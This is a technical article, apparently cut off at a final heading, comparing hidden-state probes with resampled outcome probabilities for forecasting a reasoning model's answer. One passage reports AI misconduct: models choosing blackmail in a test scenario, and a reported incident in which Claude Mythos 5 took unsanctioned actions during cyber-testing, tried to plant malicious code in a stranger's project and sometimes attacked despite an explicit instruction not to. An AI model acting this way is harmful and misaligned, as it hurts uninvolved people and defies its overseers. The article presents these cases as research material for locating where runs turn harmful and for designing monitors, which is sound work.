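# Predicting a language model's eventual answer: hidden-state probes compared with resampled outcome probabilities

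## Sampled reasoning, hidden states and probes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Two main tools can predict, partway through, how that working will end. Resampling restarts the model many times from the current point and counts the endings. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the ending from the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe is faster and takes much less compute to run than resampling but, unlike resampling, requires access to the model's internals. Both tools give a probability for each possible ending. The claim that models settle on an answer before they visibly reason depends heavily on the assumption that these probabilities estimate the same thing.

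### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the usual formula for the conversion, the softmax:

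$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes the same operation in a form that is easier to calculate by hand: raise each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescale so that they sum to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always picking the top token is called greedy decoding. Many set-ups also exclude unlikely tokens with top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$.

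Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should give the same text every time, but the output of commercial services still varies, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend running reasoning models at temperatures from 0.6 to 1 rather than with greedy decoding, partly because the models can get stuck in repetitive loops at low temperatures. Reasoning models therefore normally run with some randomness, and any statement about how often a model reaches an answer holds only for particular sampling settings.

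A trajectory is one complete sampled run, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning text, and the final answer or action. A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a chosen token. The outcome is the final answer or action, sorted into one of a fixed set of categories, such as options A to D.

The same prompt can lead to different outcomes because tokens sampled early constrain everything after them. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model that must name the British head of state and begins by writing the current year. The sensible answer is Queen Elizabeth if it samples "2021" and King Charles if it samples "2024". By the last few tokens, the preceding text makes the answer nearly certain, so a confident final sentence is poor evidence that the answer was likely earlier in the run.

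How much outcomes vary depends on the model and the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a small check at temperature 0.6, in which three samples per question all agreed on 75% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B on a mathematics benchmark, and on 93% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of logic questions. This is a lenient test, because a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time would still produce three matching answers about 73% of the time. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found much more variation on some prompts. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to invite a job applicant to interview, ran each prompt 100 times, and selected eight prompts with mixed verdicts, on which the model answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. They argue that a reasoning model defines a distribution over trajectories, and that studying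 a single trajectory is not enough to work out what caused the answer.

### An example with two live answers

In an invented example, a model is asked about a shop that cuts the price of a coat by 20% and later raises the reduced price by 20%. Compared with the original, is the final price A) 4% higher, B) unchanged, C) 2% lower or D) 4% lower? The model writes 120 tokens. In the first 50, it restates the problem and writes that the two changes might cancel out, or might not, because the increase applies to a smaller amount. It then multiplies 0.8 by 1.2, gets 0.96, and answers D.

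Suppose we keep the first 50 tokens, discard the rest, and let the model finish 100 times. If 60 runs do the multiplication and end in D, while 40 continue with "so the changes cancel" and end in B, the resampled outcome probability of D at token 50 is about 0.6. If we restarted from token 80, after the model has written 0.96, almost all runs would end in D. The outcome curve plots the probability of D against token position.

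Real runs behave like this too. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Llama-3.2 3B Instruct answered a four-option question about the profit on a resold book. The correct answer was B, a 3% profit. At token 114 the model sampled the word "loss", and the restarted endings shifted from B towards D, a 3% loss, which was the run's final answer.

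### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are its hidden states (or activations). The hidden states at token 50 depend only on tokens 1 to 50. At the last layer, a fixed linear map turns the hidden state into scores for the next token. The last-layer state at token 50 therefore fully determines the probabilities for token 51, but the model still has to make 70 random draws to reach the answer.

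To build a probe for a model's eventual answer, researchers run the model on many questions, save its hidden states, and label each state with the answer the model reached in that run. They then fit a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state, and test it on new questions. They don't change the language model itself. Because the label is the model's own answer, right or wrong, the probe predicts what the model will say, not which answer is correct.

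The simplest version is the linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace to Alain and Bengio in 2016. For a hidden state $h$ and several possible outcomes it computes

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. A linear probe takes one vector, and a prefix has many, so somebody has to decide which to use. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, try several options: the last token's vector, the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and a weighted sum.

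An attention probe learns the weighting instead. In its basic form it has two learned vectors, a query $q$ and a value $v$, and its score is

$$\sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}$$

The query determines how much each token counts, and the value determines what evidence that token contributes. With four possible answers, the probe produces four scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. For a forecast made at token 50, the sums must include only tokens up to and including token 50. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) restricts the sums further to a window of the most recent sentences, because pooling over the whole prefix mixes early reasoning with late and lets position bias the result.

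Whether a probe can predict the model's eventual answer may depend on the kind of probe. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained attention and linear probes on DeepSeek-R1 as it answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of mostly factual knowledge. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the attention probe predicted the model's eventual answer 87.98% of the time. A linear probe on a single token was right 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They attribute the gap to the information being present only at particular tokens, which a probe has to find. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

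They also trained an attention probe on random labels, which reached 28.24%, and concluded that the real probe reads out information already present rather than working out the answers itself. The control does not establish this, because random labels offer nothing to learn, and a probe trained on them would fail whether or not the real probe does some of the computation. Even a clear success would show only that the hidden states represent the information, not that the model uses it, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of probing.

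Probes are attractive because they take little compute. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so only the probe itself is extra. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier with comparable accuracy. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Resampling takes far more compute. Zur and colleagues estimate that analysing a single trajectory token by token requires generating on the order of millions of tokens.

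### Need the two agree?

Back to the coat. Suppose an attention probe, reading the hidden states up to token 50, gives D a probability of 0.9, while 60 of the 100 restarts end in D. Nothing in the construction of either number forces them to match. The 0.6 estimates a property of this model, at these sampling settings, from this prefix. The 0.9 is the output of a function fitted to other runs on other questions, each of which supplied one ending. The probe may have picked up that runs which mention a "smaller amount" usually finish correctly, and may have no information about how close this one is to going the other way. (What the model would answer if someone cut it off at token 50 is a third quantity, and it can differ from both.)

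The probe and the resampled estimate could still agree, because a good enough probe could recover the 0.6 if the hidden states encode how uncertain the answer still is. To test this, Zur and colleagues trained their probe on the resampled distribution instead of on single endings.

The original run ended in D, so anyone who checks the probe against that run alone will conclude that 0.9 was a better forecast than 0.6. The probe's overconfidence is visible only when the other endings are included.

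### Scoring a forecast

Some scores, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), compare forecasts with what happened. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen run that reached the outcome got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two runs that end in D get forecasts for D of 0.9 and 0.6, and two that end in B get 0.7 and 0.2, the D run ranks higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every forecast would leave it unchanged, and a high AUROC is no evidence that outcomes forecast at 0.9 happen 90% of the time.

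The Brier score does depend on the forecast probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Over the 100 restarts from token 50, a forecast of 0.9 for D scores 0.33 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24. The 0.24 is the lowest score possible at that prefix, because the remaining error comes from draws the model has not yet made.

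A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so among all the cases where it gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, that outcome should follow in about 90%. Calibration is measured over a whole collection of cases, and a calibrated probe can still be useless at any particular token. If 60% of all runs end in D, a probe that gives D a probability of 0.6 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but will never detect a change in a run's likely answer. A probe that is calibrated on one dataset may also be poorly calibrated on another. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, were well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions on which the probes had not trained.

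Two further measures compare one distribution with another, which is what a comparison of probe and restarts needs. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With 0.6 and 0.4 from the restarts, against 0.9 and 0.1 from the probe, it is 0.3. KL divergence weights the mismatch by how often each outcome occurs:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

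The KL divergence is 0.31 with the restarts' outcome distribution as $p$ and the probe's as $q$, and 0.23 with the two swapped, so the order matters. It is zero only when the two distributions match. In the first order, it grows without limit as the probe's probability for an outcome that occurs in the restarts approaches zero.

### Finding where a run goes wrong

The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 matters little for the price of a coat, but it matters more when the outcome is a harmful action and someone has to find the step where the run turned towards it. The written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that step, because it can include reasons that have no effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues took 20 trajectories that ended in blackmail in a test scenario from each of four reasoning models, and restarted generation 100 times for each sentence. Sentences that laid out a plan had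 more effect on whether the run ended in blackmail than sentences about self-preservation, which look like the motive but had very little effect.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed that run in a simulation from just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked in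 every sample they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Those counts suggest that the run had turned toward its eventual outcome well before the code went in, and that restarting from earlier points would be the way to find out where. They are not quite resampled outcome probabilities, because the investigators restarted from an edited summary of the run rather than its exact tokens.

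Running that many restarts is feasible when investigating a finished run, but far too slow for a monitor that has to act while an agent is working. A probe is the obvious substitute. But if the probe's forecast jumps at a different step from the outcome curve, the monitor will raise the alarm at the wrong step, possibly too late to stop the run easily.

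## The resampled outcome probability

A jump in the outcome curve is worth investigating only if the underlying probability changed, and most of the movement in a curve estimated from few samples can be sampling noise. The noise is easy to calculate, and simple probability theory gives a limit on how much the true curve can move.

### Definition

Let $x_{<t}$ stand for the prompt and every token before position $t$. The resampled outcome probability of an outcome $a$ at that position is

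$$o_t(a) = \Pr(\text{outcome} = a \mid x_{<t})$$

when the model draws the remaining tokens at fixed sampling settings. This averages over every way the run could finish, in proportion to how likely each is. The share of $S$ restarts that end in $a$ is an estimate of this probability. (The restarts have to be sampled, since greedy restarts would all end the same way.) Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled one run per question from sixteen open models at temperature 0.7. They then restarted each run 16 times from every sixteenth token, at the same settings.

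The settings include the token limit, which can greatly affect the estimate. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, restarted a small reasoning model from 12 prefixes where a correct answer was available but the original run had ended wrong. In one set-up, the model got 4,096 more tokens and did not have to answer when they ran out. Only 16% of restarts ended correctly, largely because 76% hit the limit without giving an answer. In another, the model got the rest of the original token budget and had to answer at the limit, and about half of the restarts ended correctly. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a separate category for "no answer", which at least keeps the unfinished runs visible.

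### Forking Paths Analysis

Plain restarts give the height of the curve at each prefix, but they don't show which other token would have changed it. Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives both:

1. Generate one complete response, the base path, by greedy decoding, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. At each position, keep up to ten of those tokens, dropping any with a probability below 5%.
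3. Append each of these tokens in turn to the base path so far, and sample $S$ continuations from there. The original experiments used 30.
4. Have a second language model read each continuation and extract its final answer.
5. Average the answers at each position, weighting each token by its probability.
6. Fit a statistical model that looks for sudden changes in the resulting curve.

The fifth step uses the formula

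$$o_t(a) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}(a)$$

where $o_{t,w}(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in $a$ when the token at position $t$ is $w$. In the coat example, suppose the candidates for token 51 are "So", "Now" and "Since", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their continuations end in D 40%, 90% and 65% of the time. The probability of D is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.6.

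Bigelow and colleagues also describe weighting each sampled continuation by its own probability. If the continuations were sampled from the model, this counts the probability twice, because likely continuations already turn up more often. Equal weights then give the correct average. Dropping unlikely tokens can also distort the estimate. If the dropped tokens have a combined probability of 0.1, the estimate can be off by up to 0.1, and the analysis will omit any rare token among them that leads to a harmful action.

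In the last step, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. A Bayesian model then divides the series of distances into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how likely a break is at each position. This makes the statistics easier but can hide a fork. For example, if three answers start out equally likely, a switch from near-certainty in one to the same near-certainty in another leaves the distance unchanged.

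They applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions each, using roughly a million tokens per base path. One question required identifying the American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The probability immediately shifted almost entirely to Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at seemingly unimportant tokens, such as an opening bracket in a calculation about electricity use.

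The table gives the share of questions with at least one change point and the mean survival rate. Survival is the estimated chance of generating the whole response without drawing a token that moves the outcome distribution far from the one that follows the base path's token. With two possible answers, "far" means a probability shift of more than about 0.42.

| Task | Questions with a change point | Mean survival |
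|---|---|---|
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linking several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (open-ended word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| StoryCloze (writing a story to a given ending) | 7% | 0.27 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |

CoinFlip has no change points but a survival rate of only 0.20. This is possible because change points are jumps along the path the model took, while survival depends on the alternatives it did not take.

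### Sampling noise

If the true probability is $p$, an estimate from $S$ independent restarts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

At a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 restarts and 0.035 with 200. An error of 0.11 makes it hard to identify real jumps in the probability, even if it may be tolerable for a single estimate. Suppose the true probability stays at 0.5 for 200 tokens, and someone estimates it with 20 fresh restarts at each token. Neighbouring estimates will differ by 0.3 or more about 8% of the time, so the plot will show about 16 jumps of that size even though the true probability never changed.

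For the weighted estimate, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, give the variance as

$$\sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})^2 \; \frac{o_{t,w}(a)\,\bigl(1-o_{t,w}(a)\bigr)}{S}$$

In the coat example, sampling 20 continuations for each of the three tokens gives a standard error of 0.062, compared with 0.063 for 60 plain restarts. The weighting therefore adds almost no precision here, but it is useful for showing the outcomes that follow each alternative token.

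Small samples are especially misleading when the estimated probability is near 0 or 1. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, restarted reasoning models eight times from each of several points in their reasoning, and sorted those points by whether any restart reached the correct answer. They acknowledge that a finite sample cannot establish that an answer is out of reach. An outcome with a true probability of 0.2 will be missing from all eight restarts 17% of the time. If 16 restarts all agree, the true probability could still be as low as 0.83, at the usual 95% confidence level.

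This affects any estimate of when an outcome becomes settled. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count an answer as settled from the first checkpoint where its estimated probability reaches 0.8 and stays there. With 16 restarts per checkpoint, at least 13 must give that answer at that checkpoint and every later one. An answer with a constant true probability of 0.85 would fall short at about one checkpoint in five, and each shortfall makes the answer appear to settle later. They found that answers settled earlier in instruction-tuned models and later at higher temperatures. Settling times also varied more between runs of one model on one benchmark than between models or between benchmarks, though some of that variation must be noise.

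### What the curve looks like with less noise

*Forking Fast* used far more restarts to find out. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answered 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU. Starting from greedy base paths, the researchers drew 200 continuations for every candidate token with a probability of at least 5%. They did this at every token for Llama and at every sentence for DeepSeek, and generated 1.77 billion tokens in total. For two questions they drew 1,000 continuations instead of 200. (Silico, an AI agent from the company Goodfire, produced the research and the first draft of the paper under human direction.)

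To measure the noise, they split the 1,000 continuations into separate batches and compared the curves from different batches. The distance between the curves should fall as one over the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49, and on the full set of questions it was between −0.46 and −0.48. Independent samples from any model would show this pattern, so the result only checks the sampling procedure.

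With hundreds of restarts, the curves were flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few forking points. *Forking Fast* defines a forking point as a position where the outcome distribution moves by more than a chosen total variation distance, such as 0.10, before the next measured position.

This shape allows for fewer restarts. Within a flat stretch, neighbouring tokens have nearly the same outcome probabilities, so pooling their samples is almost as good as drawing more at one token. The paper's smoothing model first cuts the curve at change points, which it finds with a standard algorithm called PELT. It then averages the answer counts within each segment, giving nearby positions more weight, and sets its parameters by testing how well the smoothed curve predicts held-out samples. The cuts are essential because averaging across a fork can cause large errors. In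 one DeepSeek example, the error in total variation distance was 0.27 without the cuts, compared with 0.009 for the full model.

For Llama, smoothing 5 restarts at every token gave the same accuracy as about 22 times as many raw restarts. This factor fell to 7.3 with 30 restarts and 1.6 with 100. With restarts at every fourth token, the factors were smaller, at 5.0, 3.3 and 1.0. Reducing restarts this much would help anyone training a probe on outcome curves, as Zur and colleagues did.

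The method does worst at the largest forks, which matter most to someone investigating a run. Near forks of at least 0.10, smoothing still improved on the raw data. At a threshold of 0.15, tested on 35 questions, the advantage was gone, and at 0.20, on 21 questions, smoothing was slightly worse than no smoothing. Errors also grew when the restart positions were further apart. With 30 restarts per position, the error near forks rose from 0.067 at every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. At wider spacings it levelled off because the analysis had missed the fork altogether. The method's 90% credible intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, and the researchers recommend ignoring them.

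A sensible way to use the method would be to find candidate forks from a smoothed curve, then run several hundred raw restarts on either side of each. It is unclear how far the results generalise, because both models have 8 billion parameters and the continuations were short, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek.

### Why a sampled curve has no expected drift

Once the model draws token $w$ at position $t$, the next value of the curve is $o_{t,w}(a)$. The weighting formula therefore makes the current value an average of the possible next values, each weighted by the chance that the model will draw the token leading to it:

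$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[o_{t+1}(a) \mid x_{<t}\bigr] = o_t(a)$$

Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.3, and the next token will either raise it to 0.5 (with probability 0.6) or lower it to 0 (with probability 0.4). The expected value after that token is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the current probability. The curve may well move, but someone who knows the current probabilities can't predict a rise or fall on average.

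A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which your expected holdings after the next round equal what you hold now. Zhou and colleagues prove the property for the probability that the final answer is correct, assuming only that the way of continuing stays fixed. The property therefore holds even if the model reasons badly. If the model often abandons correct answers, for example, the curve already includes the effect. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for single tokens: the running total of the differences between the tokens drawn and the probabilities the model gave them has an expected value of zero.

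The confidence that a model expresses in its text has no such guarantee. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate how strongly various language models favoured a position at the start and end of their reasoning. The starting view often predicted the direction of the change, with models moving further towards the position they already favoured. The guarantee can still hold for the resampled probability in the same run, because that probability would already include the effect of any predictable strengthening of the model's view on its final answer.

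The martingale property also limits how much the curve can move on average. A step in one of Zhou and colleagues' proofs implies that, from a current value $p$, the squared changes over the rest of the run add up to $p(1-p)$ on average. At 0.3 that is 0.21, of which the step in the example accounts for 0.06. From 0.5 the total is 0.25, which allows an average of at most 2.8 jumps of 0.3 or more. The noisy 200-token plot described earlier would contain about 16 such jumps. The squared changes due to noise in that plot add up to about 5, which is 20 times the most that real movement could contribute on average. Any measure of how much the outcome probability moves during a run will therefore include a lot of noise if it uses raw estimates from a few restarts, and the noise is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain.

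At a single position, the expected squared change is

$$\sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\,\bigl(o_{t,w}(a)-o_t(a)\bigr)^2$$

A large value requires both uncertainty about the next token, or entropy, and candidates that lead to different outcomes. Entropy is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to forks. On a set of mathematics problems, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) compared restarts at tokens where entropy rose sharply with restarts where it did not. Restarting after a sharp rise gave more varied text and conclusions. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy can also be high where the candidates mean almost the same thing, such as "company" and "company's", so only restarts can confirm a fork.

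### When the property fails

The no-drift result applies to runs that the model samples at the same settings as the restarts. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sample their runs this way, but Forking Paths Analysis and *Forking Fast* use greedy base paths, so the result doesn't apply to them. In the example above, greedy decoding always takes the token with probability 0.6, so the curve always rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Each point on a greedy curve is still a correct resampled probability for its prefix, but the curve can drift.

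The drift can be large without any fork. Suppose an outcome requires ten particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.9. Its resampled probability is 0.35 at the start, and along the greedy path it climbs to 1 in steps of no more than 0.1. This climb comes entirely from taking the likelier token every time, so it does not show growing conviction. Although the path has no abrupt change, a sampled run would stay on it less than half the time, which may partly explain the CoinFlip figures.

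Choosing the outcome after seeing how the run ended also creates an upward drift. In the coat example, D has a probability of 0.6 at token 50 and B has 0.4. Plotting the probability of each run's eventual answer gives an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 at token 50 and 1 at the end. This rise is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that reasoning makes the model more certain. The same applies to runs that researchers select because they ended badly, such as the blackmail runs that Macar and colleagues restarted. The probability of the bad outcome must reach 1 in every such run, so only the position and size of the rises are informative.

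### Possible endings and present computation

A high resampled probability means that the model will reliably arrive at an outcome, but the model may not have worked it out yet. For example, if a model multiplies two six-digit numbers in writing and never makes a mistake, the probability of the correct product is close to 1 before the model writes the first token. The product may still not exist anywhere in the hidden states until the model has written most of the working.

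A fork doesn't locate the computation either. When the response in the actress question named Mia Sara, the jump occurred because the software around the model chose one token over another. The model had already computed the probabilities of both names from the earlier text, and the curve doesn't show which layers or earlier tokens were responsible. Bigelow and colleagues write that by the next reasoning step the model "has already decided what its final answer will be". Their data show that once the name is in the text, nearly every continuation ends with it. This would happen whether the model held the answer internally from then on or read the name back from the text when writing its conclusion.

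*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) similarly warns that a change in its accuracy curves, which come from 16 answers at each measured position, need not reflect a change in the model's internal reasoning state. Restarts can still establish the effect of the text. If swapping one token for another changes how the runs end, with everything before it held fixed, then that token affected the outcome, whatever the model was computing when it wrote it.

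## What the model would answer if stopped now

Suppose the model answering the coat question has written that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel out, and has just begun to check this with a coat that costs 100. If someone makes it answer now, it will probably choose B, unchanged. If it continues, it will almost certainly find that the price goes from 100 to 80 and then to 96, and choose D. Say the forced answer is B with a probability of 0.9, while 95 of 100 restarts from this point end in D. Both figures are correct, because the first measures what the model would answer now and the second estimates what it would answer after it finishes reasoning.

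A model can also answer wrongly if stopped now, even though it would have reached the right answer by continuing. For example, a model that multiplies six-digit numbers without mistakes when it writes out the steps would probably get the product wrong if it had to answer immediately.

Much of the evidence that models decide early comes from forcing them to answer mid-run. This shows how well the model could answer at that point, but inferring how the run will end requires a further argument.

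### Forcing an answer

To force an answer, researchers cut the reasoning at a chosen token. They add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read off the probabilities of the possible answers. If $s$ is the added text, the forced-answer probability of $a$ is

$$f_t(a) = \Pr(\text{answer} = a \mid x_{<t},\, s)$$

This takes very little computation, because the model has to generate only the answer.

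The forced and resampled probabilities meet at the end of the reasoning, when the model has nothing left to sample except the answer. As long as the added text does not itself influence the answer,

$$o_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_{\text{end}}(a) \mid x_{<t}\bigr]$$

The gap between the forced and resampled probabilities at any earlier token is therefore the average change that the rest of the reasoning will make to the forced probability. In the coat example, the forced probability of B is 0.9 and will fall to 0.05 on average. Resampled probabilities have no expected drift, but forced answers usually drift in a predictable direction because reasoning tends to improve them.

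*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' answers change as they reason by forcing answers from five open models after each tenth of their reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with all of it. Across that benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gains ranged from 18 to 33 percentage points. Before the reasoning starts, the average resampled probability of a correct answer equals the final accuracy, so answers forced at that point understate the models' chances of answering correctly by the same 18 to 33 points.

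In another experiment, Ballon and colleagues took partial reasoning that had led one model to a wrong forced answer and gave it to a second, usually stronger model. A fifth of the way through the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the second model chose correctly 21–34% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 43–68% of the time if it could continue reasoning first. Four fifths of the way through, the figures were 16–25% and 26–50%. The second model continued another model's text, so these rates may not apply to a model correcting itself. Forced and free answers can also differ within a single model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, for a model trained to forecast events, the forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of test questions.

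The result also depends on how the researchers force the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models, when cut off very early, carried on reasoning in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction to give only an answer. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often wrote the LaTeX command for a boxed answer in its reasoning, which biased its forced answer towards option A. As a result, its measured accuracy fell over the last 10% of its reasoning.

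### How long before the verdict?

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when a model's preferred answer stops changing. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and a five-line template to fill in. The first three lines contain the sums, the fourth states whether the total is even or odd, and the fifth answers yes or no.

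At every token before the verdict, they took all the wordings $Y$ that would mean yes and all the wordings $N$ that would mean no, and computed the log-odds

$$\delta_t = \ln \frac{\sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{n \in N} p(n \mid x_{<t})}$$

Suppose that, in the middle of the sums, the model has a probability of 0.00008 of writing "Verdict: yes" next and 0.00001 of writing "Verdict: no". It will almost certainly write neither, because it still has sums to do. The log-odds of yes over no are ln 8, or about 2.1, and yes has 89% of the probability that the two answers share. Both answers begin with "Verdict", so the probability of that word cancels in the ratio. The log-odds therefore measure the model's preference between yes and no if the verdict line began now, which is effectively a forced answer.

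They then define three quantities:

- **Answer onset** is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can read the verdict.
- **Commitment time** is the earliest token before onset at which the preferred answer is the eventual one, the log-odds are at least 2 in size (a probability of 0.88), and the preferred answer does not change again before onset.
- **Lead** is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

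The table gives results for 96 questions in each parity condition and 64 in the comparison. In the stricter run, the researchers controlled the output format more tightly and scored the answers only after checking that the program could read them. The last column shows how often the preferred answer matched the eventual one at the point chosen by a stopping rule. The rule stops as soon as the log-odds reach 2 in absolute value and the preferred answer has not changed over the last three available positions.

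| Task | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter run | Early stop matches eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Same, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Same, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The mean parity leads overstate the typical lead because a minority of long leads pulls them up. The medians are only 9 or 10 tokens. The template also makes the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, which reveals the answer. That word comes only a few tokens before the verdict, but this could account for most of a lead of three or four tokens.

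The last column is more informative. In the parity tasks, the rule stopped almost at the first token, and the confident forced answer it picked was right no more often than chance, even though the model went on to answer every question correctly. This is the coat problem in real data. In the comparison task, the early preference usually lasted, perhaps because a model can often judge which sum is larger before working it out. It usually lasted even when it was wrong. Of the ten runs that ended in a wrong answer, eight met the definition of commitment to that answer, with an average lead of 19 tokens.

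All of these runs used greedy decoding, and Zhang and colleagues explain why greedy restarts would have been uninformative. Greedy decoding always picks the same next token after the same text, so a restart from any point, even the first token, reproduces the rest of the run and its answer. The restarts would match the original answer 100% of the time, which would look like commitment from the outset but would happen with any deterministic program. Restarts sampled at an ordinary temperature would avoid this problem, but the researchers left sampled decoding to future work. "Committed" in their study therefore means that the forced answer has stopped changing along one greedy path, which does not show whether the resampled outcome is settled.

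They also trained linear probes to predict the log-odds from the hidden state of the latest token. On new questions in the same format, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the true values. When a probe was trained on the other parity formats and tested on the reworded prompt, the correlation was only 0.38 to 0.44. Probes trained on all three formats together did well on each of them, so the hidden states for the reworded prompt did contain the information, but the direction learned from the other formats predicted it poorly. Someone who applied the probe to a slightly different prompt could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had not yet formed a preference.

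Steering along a probe's direction had little effect. At its strongest, it moved the log-odds by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical distance from zero of about 2.6, and it changed none of the final answers in a small test.

### The last change of answer

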